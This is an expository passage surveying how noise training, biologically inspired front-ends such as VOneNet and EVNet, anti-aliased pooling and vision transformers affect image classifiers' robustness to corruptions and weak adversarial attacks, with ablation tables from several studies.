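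*Frequency Regularization* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that frequency alone explains which corruptions noise training helps against. Its experiments used an L2 penalty, which keeps a network's weights small and, in a linear model, is identical to training on Gaussian noise. In a deep network, the penalty increased reliance on low frequencies and helped with low-resolution images. But under Gaussian noise, accuracy fell faster with the penalty than without it. The paper suggests that the network had lost redundant features that would have helped when noise damaged the low frequencies too.

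### When the distribution matters

Training on one type of noise sometimes protects a classifier equally well against another. In tests by Rusak and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 tolerated Gaussian and uniform noise up to the same size, about 39, and training on Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 raised both limits to about 75. A likely reason is that each filter in ResNet-50's first layer adds up 147 numbers, and the sum of that many small independent disturbances follows nearly the same bell curve whether they are Gaussian or uniform. The sum is further from a bell curve when the noise changes a few pixels by a large amount and leaves the rest untouched.

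Noise from the trained generator shows how much the distribution can matter. In the basic version, this noise is independent from pixel to pixel, as Gaussian noise is, so its spectrum is flat apart from any overall shift in brightness or colour. But after the same Gaussian training, the network tolerated this noise only up to a size of 32, less than half its limit for Gaussian noise.

Whether training on Gaussian noise helps against impulse noise probably depends on how strong the impulse noise is. In tests by Yin and colleagues, Gaussian training raised accuracy on the benchmark's impulse noise by 26 points on ImageNet and 29 on CIFAR-10. Geirhos and colleagues found no such transfer between their two kinds of noise, but they replaced up to 95% of the pixels.

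*Noise2Noise Revisited* (2026) reports a similar pattern for networks that denoise images rather than classify them. Networks trained only on Gaussian noise coped well when 10% of pixel values were corrupt, beating BM3D, a classical method designed for Gaussian noise, by at least 7 decibels. Their lead shrank to about one decibel at 30%, and every method failed at 60%. The same networks handled speckle noise much better than the researchers had expected. Speckle varies with brightness, but at each pixel it is still drawn from a bell curve centred on zero.

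## How does a built-in model of the primary visual cortex affect robustness?

A developer can instead build robustness into the network's architecture. Dapello, Marques and colleagues replaced the first layers of several networks with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1) and called the result a VOneNet (*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, 2020). With this front-end, ResNet-50 became much more accurate under weak adversarial attacks and slightly more accurate on common corruptions. But most of the gain under attack depends on the V1 model's random noise, which stays on during training.

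### Networks that resemble V1

Dapello and colleagues started from a pattern among 30 existing networks. To measure how closely each network resembled V1, they used recordings of 102 macaque V1 neurons responding to 450 images of textures and noise. They fitted weighted sums of a network's internal signals to the neurons' responses to most of the images, then checked how much of the variation in responses to the remaining images these sums predicted.

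They also attacked each network with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker uses the network's weights to find the direction in which changing the pixels raises the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. One attack could change each pixel by at most 1/1020 of the brightness range, a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

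Across 30 networks, those that predicted V1 better were also more accurate under attack, with a correlation of 0.85. The three networks trained on adversarial attacks predicted V1 best. Without them the correlation was 0.73, so resemblance to V1 statistically accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy under attack. Accuracy on clean images doesn't explain the pattern, because dividing each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy raised the correlation across all 30 to 0.94.

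This correlation makes a V1 front-end worth trying, but it can't show that resembling V1 makes a network robust. Robustness could instead make networks resemble V1, since networks given adversarial training, which is meant only to improve robustness, also came to resemble V1. A third property, such as relying less on fine detail, could also produce both. The 30 networks are not independent cases, since many belong to the same few families and all were trained on ImageNet. The correlation also concerns only adversarial attacks, so it gives no reason to expect better results on images with fog or grain.

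Building a model of V1 into a network and measuring the effect is a stronger test, and the result only partly supports the idea. The finished front-end predicted the V1 recordings better than any of the networks with standard training. With its noise removed, it predicted them about as well but was much less robust to attack, so resemblance to V1, at least by this measure, is not enough for robustness.

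### From pixels to noisy responses

The front-end begins with 512 of the striped Gabor filters, each with the formula

$$
G(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\!\Big[-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{x'^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y'^2}{\sigma_y^2}\Big)\Big]\cos(2\pi f x'+\varphi),
$$

$$
x'=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta .
$$

The angle θ sets the orientation of the stripes, $f$ sets their spatial frequency, and the phase φ sets where the light and dark bands fall. The exponential makes the pattern fade over a distance σₓ across the stripes and σᵧ along them.

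Dapello and colleagues drew each filter's orientation, frequency, size and shape at random from the distributions physiologists have measured among neurons in primate V1, and kept the filters fixed throughout training. Frequencies are in cycles per degree of the visual field, and the model treats an image 224 pixels wide as 8 degrees wide. A filter at 2 cycles per degree therefore has one light and one dark stripe every 14 pixels, and the finest filters have one of each every 5 pixels. The filters cover 25 by 25 pixels, compared with 7 by 7 in the first layer of ResNet-50, so they can respond to much broader patterns.

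Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells and half imitate complex cells. Write $L_\varphi$ for the output of a filter with phase φ at one position in the image. The two kinds of response are

$$
r_{\text{simple}}=\max(0,\,L_\varphi),\qquad
r_{\text{complex}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{L_\varphi^2+L_{\varphi+\pi/2}^2}.
$$

A simple cell keeps a filter's positive outputs and sets negative ones to zero. A complex cell combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. Suppose the image contains stripes that match the first filter exactly, so that its output $L_\varphi$ is 1 and the second filter's output is 0. If the stripes move by a quarter of a cycle, $L_\varphi$ drops to 0 and the second filter's output becomes 1 or −1. The simple cell's response falls from 1 to 0, while the complex cell's stays at 0.71. Complex cells add some tolerance to small shifts, and simple cells preserve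 the exact position of an edge.

The next stage adds noise. A real V1 neuron fires a different number of times whenever the same picture appears, and the variance of that number is roughly equal to its mean. The front-end imitates this with a separate random draw for every response:

$$
R=r+\sqrt r\,z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,1).
$$

Shot noise follows the same rule, but it disturbs pixels instead of filter responses. To set a realistic noise level in the front-end, Dapello and colleagues rescaled the filter responses before adding noise, so that their average matched the 0.324 spikes a V1 neuron fires in 25 milliseconds of viewing an image. At that average, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, which is larger than the response itself. A single unit is therefore very unreliable, but the front-end has about 1.6 million units (512 at each of 56 by 56 positions), and later layers can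 combine many of them.

Finally, a trainable layer of 1x1 filters compresses the 512 signals at each position to the 64 that the rest of ResNet-50 takes as input. This layer and everything after it train in the usual way on clean photographs.

### Separating the filters from the noise

To find out which parts of the front-end matter, Dapello and colleagues removed or altered one part at a time and retrained the whole network. The table uses their results to show the effect of the noise separately from that of the rest of the design. Accuracies are in per cent, and the attack column is an average over six weak attacks.

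| Network | Under attack | 15 corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 75.6 |
| With the V1 front-end, noise removed | 20.5 | 41.5 | 74.3 |
| With the complete V1 front-end | 51.1 | 40.0 | 71.7 |

The architectural part of VOneNet, its fixed filters and two cell types, raised accuracy by 4.1 points under attack and 2.7 points on corrupted images. Adding the noise raised accuracy under attack by another 30.6 points but lowered it by 1.5 points on corrupted images and 2.6 points on clean ones. VOneNet's large gain is therefore in accuracy under attack, and most of it comes from the noise.

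The results for individual corruptions make the division clearer. The last column is for a front-end with its noise but without the filters above 2 cycles per degree.

| Corruption | ResNet-50 | Complete front-end | No noise | No fine filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (average of three) | 27.3 | 33.3 | 35.5 | 40.3 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 26.1 | 35.7 | 30.2 | 47.2 |
| Pixelation | 47.0 | 63.3 | 59.3 | 65.2 |
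| JPEG compression | 55.1 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 56.4 |
| Brightness | 66.8 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 57.2 |
| Contrast | 38.8 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 24.1 |
| Fog | 43.6 | 30.1 | 42.1 | 20.6 |

The complete front-end improves performance on grain, frosted glass and pixelation but reduces it on fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on noisy images. Removing the front-end's internal noise eliminates almost all of the loss on fog and contrast, and makes no difference on average across the other 13 corruptions.

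A likely reason is that fog and low contrast weaken the filters' responses more than they reduce the noise. The noise's standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the response, so when a response falls to a quarter of its original value, the noise falls only to half.

The gain on grainy pictures, by contrast, doesn't need the internal noise. Accuracy on the three noise corruptions was about two points higher without it, although results varied by a similar amount between training runs. The developer with the night camera, who worries about grain and fog rather than attackers, would do better to leave it out. Piper and colleagues left it out when they adapted VOneNets to small images, so their experiments better isolate the effect of architecture. Even without the internal noise, the eight-point gain on noise corruptions is far smaller than the gain noise training can give.

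### Removing filters and cell types

The remaining alterations had smaller effects. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the complete front-end.

| Alteration | Under attack | 15 corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No filters below 2 cycles per degree | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Simple cells replaced by complex cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
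| Complex cells replaced by simple cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Filter properties drawn evenly from the same ranges | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Removing the fine filters has much the same effect as the low-pass filter that Yin and colleagues put in front of ResNet-50. Accuracy rises on noise and most blurs, and falls on fog, contrast and clean photographs. For most purposes, the average gain of 1.9 points across corruptions would not justify the loss of 4.7 points on clean photographs.

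Simple cells matter most for accuracy on corrupted images. Removing them lowered accuracy on all 15 corruptions, by as much as nine points on frost. Complex cells discard the exact position of stripes and whether an edge runs from light to dark or the reverse. A network with only complex cells loses that information before its first trainable layer, which may be why it also does worse on clean images.

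The last row bears on whether the gain in robustness depends on matching biology. Drawing the filters' properties evenly from the same ranges, regardless of how common each value is in real neurons, changed the results little. Barbulescu and colleagues later argued that matching V1 is necessary for the gain, a dispute covered with the front-ends that followed VOneNet.

Each experiment changed only one part, so the effects can't be added together with confidence. The two changes that most improved accuracy on corruptions were removing the noise and removing the fine filters, but these tests don't show what removing both would do.

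### Why noise inside the network helps under attack

Dapello and colleagues also tried a simpler design without the V1 filters, adding the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50. Accuracy averaged over attacks and corruptions improved, but by less than half as much as with the complete V1 front-end. In the V1 front-end, the noise added about 14.6 points to this average, more than twice as much as in the ordinary network. The noise and filters therefore improve accuracy more together than their separate effects would suggest. This may be partly because trainable filters can adapt to the noise that follows them, while fixed ones cannot.

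Randomness can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because the attacker measures a different gradient of the loss each time. To counter this, Dapello and colleagues averaged ten measurements at each step of the attack. They also trained a VOneNet with noise and then switched the noise off for both the attack and the classification. Over half of the gain in robustness remained. That part must come from what the later layers learned during training, because no randomness was left to interfere with the attack.

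The penalty that explained noise training on images also applies here. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended it to noise in any layer. For squared error, noise of variance $\sigma_k^2$ in layer $k$ acts roughly like adding

$$
\frac12\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_k\sigma_k^2\,\lVert J_k(x)\rVert_F^2\Big]
$$

to the loss on clean data. $J_k$ is a table of how much each output changes when each signal in layer $k$ changes, and $\lVert J_k\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. If only the input is noisy, this is Bishop's penalty. If the noise comes after the V1 filters and has a variance equal to each response $r_i$, the same approximation gives

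$$
\frac12\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_i r_i\sum_j\Big(\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial r_i}\Big)^2\Big],
$$

where $y_j$ are the outputs. Training then discourages the later layers from depending heavily on any single filter response, above all a strong one. An attacker who can change the pixels only slightly can change the responses of fixed filters only slightly, so the outputs should move less. VOneNet's noise is too large for the approximation to be accurate, but it explains why the benefit can outlast the noise. The penalty shapes the weights, and these remain after training.

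Leaving the noise on also protects the model in another way. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) studied the set of responses that one image produces when it passes through the noisy front-end many times. They trained a linear classifier to tell the responses to a clean image from the responses to an attacked version. The classifier did worse when the attack was weaker or the noise was stronger. When the two sets of responses overlap, the later layers can hardly react to the attack, because the clean image often produces the same responses.

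Noise that hides small attacks will also hide the difference between objects if it grows large enough. In an invented example with a single response, an attack shifts the response by 0.2, and an image from another class gives a response 4 units away. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the best possible rule detects the attack 84% of the time and separates the two classes perfectly. With a standard deviation of 1, it detects the attack only 54% of the time, close to guessing, but it also confuses the two classes in about 2% of cases. In tests on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, while accuracy under attack was best at an intermediate level.

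The same study found that the biological form of the noise matters little. A VOneNet with plain Gaussian noise of the same average strength did about as well as the original. Noise added after a model of the inner ear also made a network that recognises spoken words more robust to attack. Some of the improvement remained when the noise was used only during training.

A comparison between VOneNet and noise training therefore doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. VOneNet's later layers train on noisy signals, as an ordinary network does when its images are noisy, and they keep much of the benefit once the noise is removed. But VOneNet adds its noise inside the network rather than to the images. Noise on the images, even adversarially trained noise combined with stylised images, gave ResNet-50 almost no protection against the same attacks. The version of VOneNet without internal noise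 is a fairer test of the architectural approach.

### Other filters with internal noise

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether the filters need to come from monkey data. They fitted a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with either the V1 model or a wavelet transform, a fixed set of localised wave patterns at several scales that mathematicians designed without reference to neurons. They then attacked the network with pixel changes of up to 8/255, a common limit in research on attacks and eight times the largest per-pixel limit in the main VOneNet tests.

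| Front-end | Internal noise | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model | none | 64.4 | 0.9 |
| V1 model | V1-like | 58.7 | 9.5 |
| V1 model | Gaussian, σ = 0.35 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Wavelets | none | 76.4 | 0.0 |
| Wavelets | Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 56.3 | 20.7 |
| Wavelets | Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | 46.1 | 24.8 |
| None, with adversarial training | none | 58.1 | 31.5 |

At this strength the V1 model kept only 9.5% accuracy, while adversarial training kept 31.5% with almost the same accuracy on clean images. Both the V1 and wavelet front-ends needed noise to be of real use. Wavelets with noise did more than twice as well as the V1 model with noise, so the protection doesn't depend on copying primate neurons.

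The comparison between the two front-ends is uneven because the noise was evidently much weaker relative to the V1 model's signals. Gaussian noise of σ = 0.35 lowered the V1 model's clean accuracy by about one point, whereas σ = 0.2 lowered the wavelet network's by 30. The noise's relative weakness could also explain why plain Gaussian noise failed here, whereas Dapello, Feather and colleagues found that it worked as well as the V1-like kind once they had matched the strengths.

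### Internal noise shaped by the corruption

VOneNet's noise is independent in each unit, which may be why it helps so little against corruptions. Preble and colleagues, whose matched internal noise protected a small network against motion blur, also tested many other kinds of damage. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the fourth of five severities, except in the last row, which gives accuracy under a strong PGD-type attack. The independent noise has the same total variance as the matched noise.

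| Test images | No internal noise | Independent noise | Noise matched to the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 59 | 62 | 82 |
| Impulse noise | 57 | 69 | 82 |
| Snow | 50 | 49 | 79 |
| Brightness | 57 | 44 | 84 |
| Contrast | 23 | 16 | 49 |
| Adversarial attack | 0 | 4 | 33 |

Independent noise gave little or no help against most natural corruptions, and it lowered accuracy on brightness and contrast, as the noise in VOneNet did. Matched noise helped in every row of the table. Outside the table, it failed only on elastic distortion, where no form of noise made a difference.

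The method in effect applies matched noise training in a hidden layer, and its benefits extended mainly to related corruptions. For example, noise derived from Gaussian grain also protected against impulse noise, and noise derived from snow helped with changes in brightness.

Adversarial attacks were the exception, in that internal noise derived from one attack that uses the network's weights worked about equally well against the others. Internal noise derived from Gaussian image noise worked nearly as well, or slightly better when the attack was strong. The network needed stronger internal noise against these attacks than against natural corruptions, and stronger noise reduced its accuracy on clean images. The noise worked best in the first three layers, the convolutional ones. Adversarial training still gave better protection, with 74% accuracy under a PGD attack, compared with 57% for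 the best noisy network.

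## What do other built-in visual constraints add?

VOneNet's model of V1, without its internal noise, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by 2.7 points. Other researchers have built in simpler filters, a model of the retina, other features of V1, or structures not based on biology. The successful designs raise accuracy on corrupted images by about two to four points, but one feature of V1 makes a network clearly worse.

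### Fixed filters and shortcuts

Evans, Malhotra and Bowers gave a reason for fixing a network's first filters in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, a 2021 preprint. A network picks up any cue that predicts the label, including cues that people would never use. Such a shortcut fails when noise covers it or new images lack it. Fixed filters, such as a bank of Gabor filters, can block some shortcuts because later layers receive only what the filters let through. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers found that networks with these filters coped better with noise and generalised better.

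Suppose every training photograph of an aeroplane contained one bright pixel in the same corner. A trainable filter of 7 by 7 pixels can learn to detect single bright pixels. A broad, fixed Gabor filter adds up hundreds of pixels, so one pixel hardly changes its output, and the network has to learn other features of aeroplanes. But fixed filters don't block every shortcut. Gabor filters respond to fine, repeated patterns, so a network can still recognise an elephant by its skin texture.

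Built-in filters can also target damage other than noise. *Bioinspired CNNs for border completion in occluded images* (2026) describes BorderNet, a small network with biologically inspired filters for completing interrupted borders. It was more accurate than LeNet5, an early convolutional network, on pictures of digits, letters and clothing partly hidden by stripes or grids. The pictures are very simple, and the result doesn't show whether the filters help with grainy noise.

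### A retina in front of V1

The retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, process visual signals before they reach V1. In 2024, Piper and colleagues added a fixed model of these two stages to VOneNet. The model processes an image in three steps.

The first step, light adaptation, compares each pixel $x$ with the average brightness $m$ around it:

$$
x_{\text{LA}}=\frac{x-m}{m}.
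$$

Light adaptation turns two pixels of 0.2 and 0.4, whose average is 0.3, into −0.33 and +0.33. Doubling the brightness to 0.4 and 0.8 gives the same two values, so the change doesn't affect the network. But fog adds light. If it adds 0.3 to both original pixels, light adaptation gives −0.17 and +0.17, which is half the contrast.

The second step applies difference-of-Gaussians filters, which subtract a broad blur from a narrow one:

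$$
w(x,y)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_c^2}\Big)-\frac{k_s}{k_c}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_s^2}\Big).
$$

The radius $r_c$ of the centre is smaller than the radius $r_s$ of the surround, and $k_s/k_c$ sets the strength of the surround. Such a filter responds to a spot that differs from its surroundings. It weakens broad shading and detail finer than its centre, including much of the grain in a noisy picture. Three of the four filters compare colours, as the P cells of the visual system do. The fourth is broader and does not compare colours, imitating the M cells.

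The third step, contrast normalisation, divides each response by the typical response nearby plus a constant. With the constant at 0.3, a response of 0.4 among others of the same size becomes 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. If fog halves all the responses to 0.2, the result is 0.2/0.5, or 0.40, so the normalised response falls by 30% instead of 50%. In the 2024 model, only the M-cell filter had this step.

Piper and colleagues tested the retinal model alone and in front of the V1 model. They call the first network RetinaNet (unrelated to the object detector of that name) and the second EVNet. They trained four copies of each network on Tiny ImageNet without internal noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18, with the corruptions averaged by category.

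| Front-end | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 29.9 | 22.0 | 58.0 |
| V1 | 25.3 | 17.5 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 24.3 | 57.4 |
| Retina (RetinaNet) | 24.5 | 18.2 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 24.7 | 57.6 |
| Retina and V1 (EVNet) | 26.6 | 18.8 | 24.1 | 34.4 | 26.0 | 55.7 |

RetinaNet's published relative gain of 12.3% is just under three percentage points, and EVNet's 18.5% is about four. EVNet also lost 2.3 points of clean accuracy, while RetinaNet lost almost none.

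The gains from the retina and V1 stages partly overlap. Separately they gained 2.7 and 2.3 points, but together they gained 3.9, less than the sum of 5.0. The benefit of a front-end also depends on the network behind it. With VGG-16 in place of ResNet-18, the V1 model gained only about half a point, the retinal model 2.3 and the two together 3.6.

### The same design on ImageNet

A year later, the same group moved to full-sized photographs in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025), which put a revised EVNet in front of ResNet-50. They tuned the retinal stage until its responses to moving stripes matched six measured properties of LGN neurons, such as the size of a cell's centre and surround. They also gave both stages internal noise.

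EVNet reached 41.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 38.8% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 40.4% for the EVNet paper's version of VOneNet. This was a relative gain of 8% over ResNet-50, but clean accuracy fell from 75.4% to 70.4%.

The summary of the 2025 paper gives a larger figure, a 9.3% improvement (in percentage points) on a combined robustness score. The score averages accuracy under attack, on corrupted images, and on drawings, cartoons and other unusual renditions. EVNet gained 20 points under attack, about 3 on corruptions and about 5 on renditions, so more than 70% of the improvement comes from accuracy under attack. For a developer concerned with grain or fog, the gain on corruptions is more relevant than the combined score.

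There, accuracy rose by 10.4 points on noise, 2.9 on blur and 4.0 on digital corruptions, but fell by 5.5 on weather. (The published averages are consistent only if brightness counts as a digital corruption, so weather here means snow, frost and fog.) In the 2024 experiments, the same kind of front-end had improved accuracy on weather too.

Internal noise probably explains much of this reversal. The 2024 networks had none, and removing it from the original VOneNet had eliminated most of that network's loss on fog. The revised light adaptation may also have contributed, because it compares each pixel with the average of the whole image instead of its neighbourhood, so it can't correct for fog that is thicker in one part of the picture. But VOneNet, which has no light adaptation, showed the same reversal between the two sets of experiments. Piper and colleagues did not train an ImageNet version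 without internal noise, which would have settled the question.

The pattern held for other networks. On corrupted images, EVNet raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, from 30.3% to 34.1%, and of CORnet-Z, a small network modelled on the visual system, from 18.0% to 21.3%. Both gains came mostly from images with added noise, and accuracy on images with weather effects fell. Accuracy on clean images fell by 6.7 and 8.5 points respectively, more than it did for ResNet-50. Piper and colleagues suggest that compact networks have less spare capacity to adapt to an unfamiliar front-end.

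### Taking the front-end apart

Piper and colleagues removed one part at a time and retrained the network to see which parts matter. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the attack column is the average over six weak attacks.

| Network | Noise | Weather | All 15 | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 38.8 | 75.4 | 16.4 |
| VOneNet | 35.9 | 32.6 | 40.4 | 72.9 | 50.5 |
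| EVNet | 39.6 | 30.6 | 41.9 | 70.4 | 53.8 |
| EVNet without the V1 stage | 41.2 | 32.6 | 42.7 | 71.6 | 51.8 |
| without P cells | 42.7 | 19.6 | 34.9 | 60.7 | 46.7 |
| without M cells | 41.1 | 30.6 | 42.1 | 70.3 | 54.0 |
| without light adaptation | 35.2 | 29.2 | 40.4 | 69.8 | 55.1 |
| without contrast normalisation | 39.2 | 30.4 | 41.7 | 70.7 | 53.5 |
| without retinal noise | 39.9 | 32.2 | 41.9 | 72.6 | 48.5 |

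The network without the V1 stage did best on corruptions. It also beat EVNet on clean images and lost only two points under attack. The case for stacking the two stages is therefore weaker on full-sized photographs than on small images, where the two together beat the retina alone. Removing the V1 stage also removes the noise it adds, which may explain the improvement on weather corruptions. However, the lead on corruptions is only 0.8 points, and each variant had only two training runs.

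Contrast normalisation, the step best suited to fog in principle, made almost no difference to weather or to anything else in the table. Light adaptation helped mainly with noise. Without retinal noise, accuracy on corruptions stayed at 41.9% and clean accuracy rose by about two points, but accuracy under attack fell by five. (The researchers strengthened the noise in the V1 stage to compensate, so this variant still had internal noise.)

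The P cells matter most, since they supply three of the four channels and all of the colour. Without them, the network had only one coarse, colourless channel. It was then the best of all on noise and by far the worst on weather, a more extreme version of the trade-off from a low-pass filter.

The same variants test the argument about shortcuts. Piper and colleagues showed the networks pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Of the answers that matched either cue, 19% matched the shape for ResNet-50, 32% for VOneNet and 49% for EVNet, so the fixed front-ends did make the networks rely less on texture. But blocking a shortcut doesn't help if the filters also remove information that the network needs. Without P cells, the share of answers that matched the shape rose to 78%, but accuracy on corruptions fell to four points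 below that of an ordinary ResNet-50.

### How closely must the filters copy V1?

When Dapello and colleagues sampled the properties of VOneNet's filters uniformly instead of from measurements of monkey neurons, accuracy on corrupted images fell by only 1.1 points. Barbulescu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, but concluded in their title that matching V1 is necessary.

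They trained four networks of each kind, with the internal noise removed. The version with biological statistics did better than the version with evenly drawn filters on all 15 corruptions, and slightly better on clean images. In relative terms, averaged over the corruptions, the biological version was 7.85% more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-18, and the evenly drawn version was 8.72% less accurate than the biological one. Multiplying the two (1.0785 × 0.9128) puts the evenly drawn version at about 98% of the ordinary network's accuracy, so the evenly drawn Gabor filters gave no benefit on average.

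The VOneNet results are more consistent with this than they seem. The complete front-end had gained only 1.2 points over ResNet-50 on corruptions, so the 1.1-point loss from drawing the filters evenly cancels nearly all of the gain. In both experiments, the front-end with evenly drawn filters did about as well as no front-end. But the difference in VOneNet is small enough to be chance, while Barbulescu and colleagues found a difference on every corruption.

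The two designs also differ in ways that could make the filters matter more in the later experiment. VOneNet kept its internal noise, which lowered accuracy on corruptions and may have hidden some of the filters' effect. The small images may matter too. Piper and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the comparison of filters, let the filters for Tiny ImageNet reach 11.3 cycles per degree, which is one light and one dark stripe every three pixels. The finest filters in the original VOneNet had one of each every five pixels. If the comparison used the same range as Piper and colleagues, drawing evenly from it would have added many filters close to the finest detail the pixels can show.

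Barbulescu and colleagues looked for a cause inside the networks. Real V1 neurons rarely combine a very high spatial frequency with very few stripes, but a sampler that draws the two properties independently produces many such filters, and they respond strongly. The researchers estimated the influence of each group of filters by multiplying the number of filters by their average response and by the average weight that the next layer gave them. Between the two versions, the next layer's weights for similar filters had a correlation of 0.75, but the groups' influence had a correlation of only 0.18. The most influential filters were tiny and very fine in the evenly drawn version, and somewhat larger and coarser in the biological version.

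This suggests that the biological mixture may help simply because it depends less on the finest detail, where noise does the most damage, and not because it resembles biology. Barbulescu and colleagues reject this explanation because both versions contain similar numbers of fine filters, but their own estimate shows that the number of filters is a poor guide to their influence. Better evidence against this explanation is that accuracy also rose on fog and contrast, where merely giving up fine detail lowers accuracy.

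"Necessary" is still too strong. The experiment compared one biological mixture with one alternative, and a third mixture that lacks the tiny, fine filters and is not based on monkey data might do as well. The retinal model of Piper and colleagues has no V1 filters, and it did slightly better than the V1 model on the same kind of test.

### More like V1 and less accurate

If robustness came from resembling V1, adding more features of V1 should increase it. Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, built several into the early layers of ResNet-50:

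- centre-surround filters like those of the retina, but with trainable sizes
- local filters, where each position in the image has its own filter and does not share one with the rest
- tuned normalisation, which divides a signal by the activity of signals for different features at the same position
- cortical magnification, which gives the centre of the image more space than the edges, as V1 does

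For tuned normalisation, the output of channel $c$ at a given position is

$$
x'_c=\frac{x_c}{1+\sum_k p_k\,x_k},
$$

where the weights $p_k$ follow a bell curve centred on a channel half the list away from $c$. The network learns the width of the curve. A strong response to one feature therefore holds down the response to another.

The researchers trained each network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They then froze every layer except the last, retrained that layer on Tiny ImageNet, and tested the network on the corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The V1 score, from 0 to 1, combines how well a network predicts recordings from V1 neurons with how closely its units' properties match those of the neurons.

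| Added to ResNet-50 | V1 score | Clean | 15 corruptions | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.550 | 74.2 | 27.8 | 20.7 |
| Centre-surround filters | 0.545 | 73.9 | 27.7 | 20.4 |
| Local filters | 0.550 | 74.1 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Tuned normalisation | 0.547 | 74.0 | 28.3 | 20.5 |
| Cortical magnification | 0.587 | 68.3 | 22.2 | 16.2 |
| All four | 0.605 | 69.4 | 23.1 | 16.4 |

Of the four features, cortical magnification raised the V1 score most but also reduced accuracy most, from about 21% to 16% on noise. The network with all four features resembled V1 most but did no better. Only tuned normalisation raised accuracy on corrupted images, and its gain of half a percentage point was no larger than the variation between training runs.

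Magnification made the network worse at recognising objects but hardly increased the accuracy it lost to corruption. Accuracy fell by about 46 points between clean and corrupted images both with and without magnification. The transformation enlarges the middle of the picture and squeezes the rest, so it discards detail from any object near the edge. Pogoncheff and colleagues suggest moving the enlarged region to the object of interest.

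Freezing the early layers also limits the test, since the networks could not adjust their features to the new dataset. Even so, resembling V1 was not linked to resisting corruptions in this test, although Dapello and colleagues found that it was linked to resisting attacks among 30 networks.

EVNet's variants also show that resemblance to V1 and robustness can change independently. On the part of the V1 score that compares the properties of units with those of neurons, EVNet scored 0.826. Removing contrast normalisation lowered this to 0.768 and left robustness unchanged. Removing the P cells raised it to 0.845, the highest value of any variant, but accuracy on corruptions fell sharply. Brain-like features should therefore be judged by their effect on accuracy, which resemblance to V1 predicts poorly.

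### Pooling without false patterns

Anti-aliased pooling is a small structural change that isn't based on a biological model. Convolutional networks repeatedly shrink their internal maps, often by keeping only every second value. If one row of a map is 0, 1, 0, 1, this leaves 0, 0, or 1, 1 if the picture moves by one position. A fine pattern has become a false broad area of dark or bright, an error called aliasing. Grain contains a lot of detail fine enough to cause it.

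Blurring the map slightly before shrinking it fixes this. Averaging each value with its neighbour turns the row into 0.5 everywhere, wherever the pattern starts. Blurring also averages out random noise. If the noise is independent at each position, a common 3 by 3 blur, with weights of 1, 2 and 1 in each direction, reduces its standard deviation to 37.5% of the original.

A ResNet-50 with anti-aliased pooling reached 41.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary network. This gain of 2.2 points is close to the 2.7 that VOneNet's filters and cell types gave without noise, and anti-aliased pooling needs no data from neurons. Blurring inside the network also removes less information than low-pass filtering the input, because a filter in an early layer can still detect fine stripes before the blur, which then affects only the map of where the stripes are.

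### Vision transformers

A vision transformer differs much more from ResNet-50, because it has to learn from data much of what convolution builds in. The small transformer that Mintun and colleagues tested had an error rate nearly 14 points lower than a standard ResNet-50's on ImageNet-C and more than 16 points lower on their benchmark of unfamiliar corruptions, which are far larger improvements than any front-end gave.

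The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the two networks were also trained differently. Developers usually train transformers with much heavier augmentation than the standard ResNet-50 receives. Training alone can make a difference this large on ImageNet-C, as DeepAugment combined with AugMix did for ResNet-50. But that combination gained much less on the unfamiliar corruptions, so heavier augmentation of that kind would not explain all of the transformer's advantage there.

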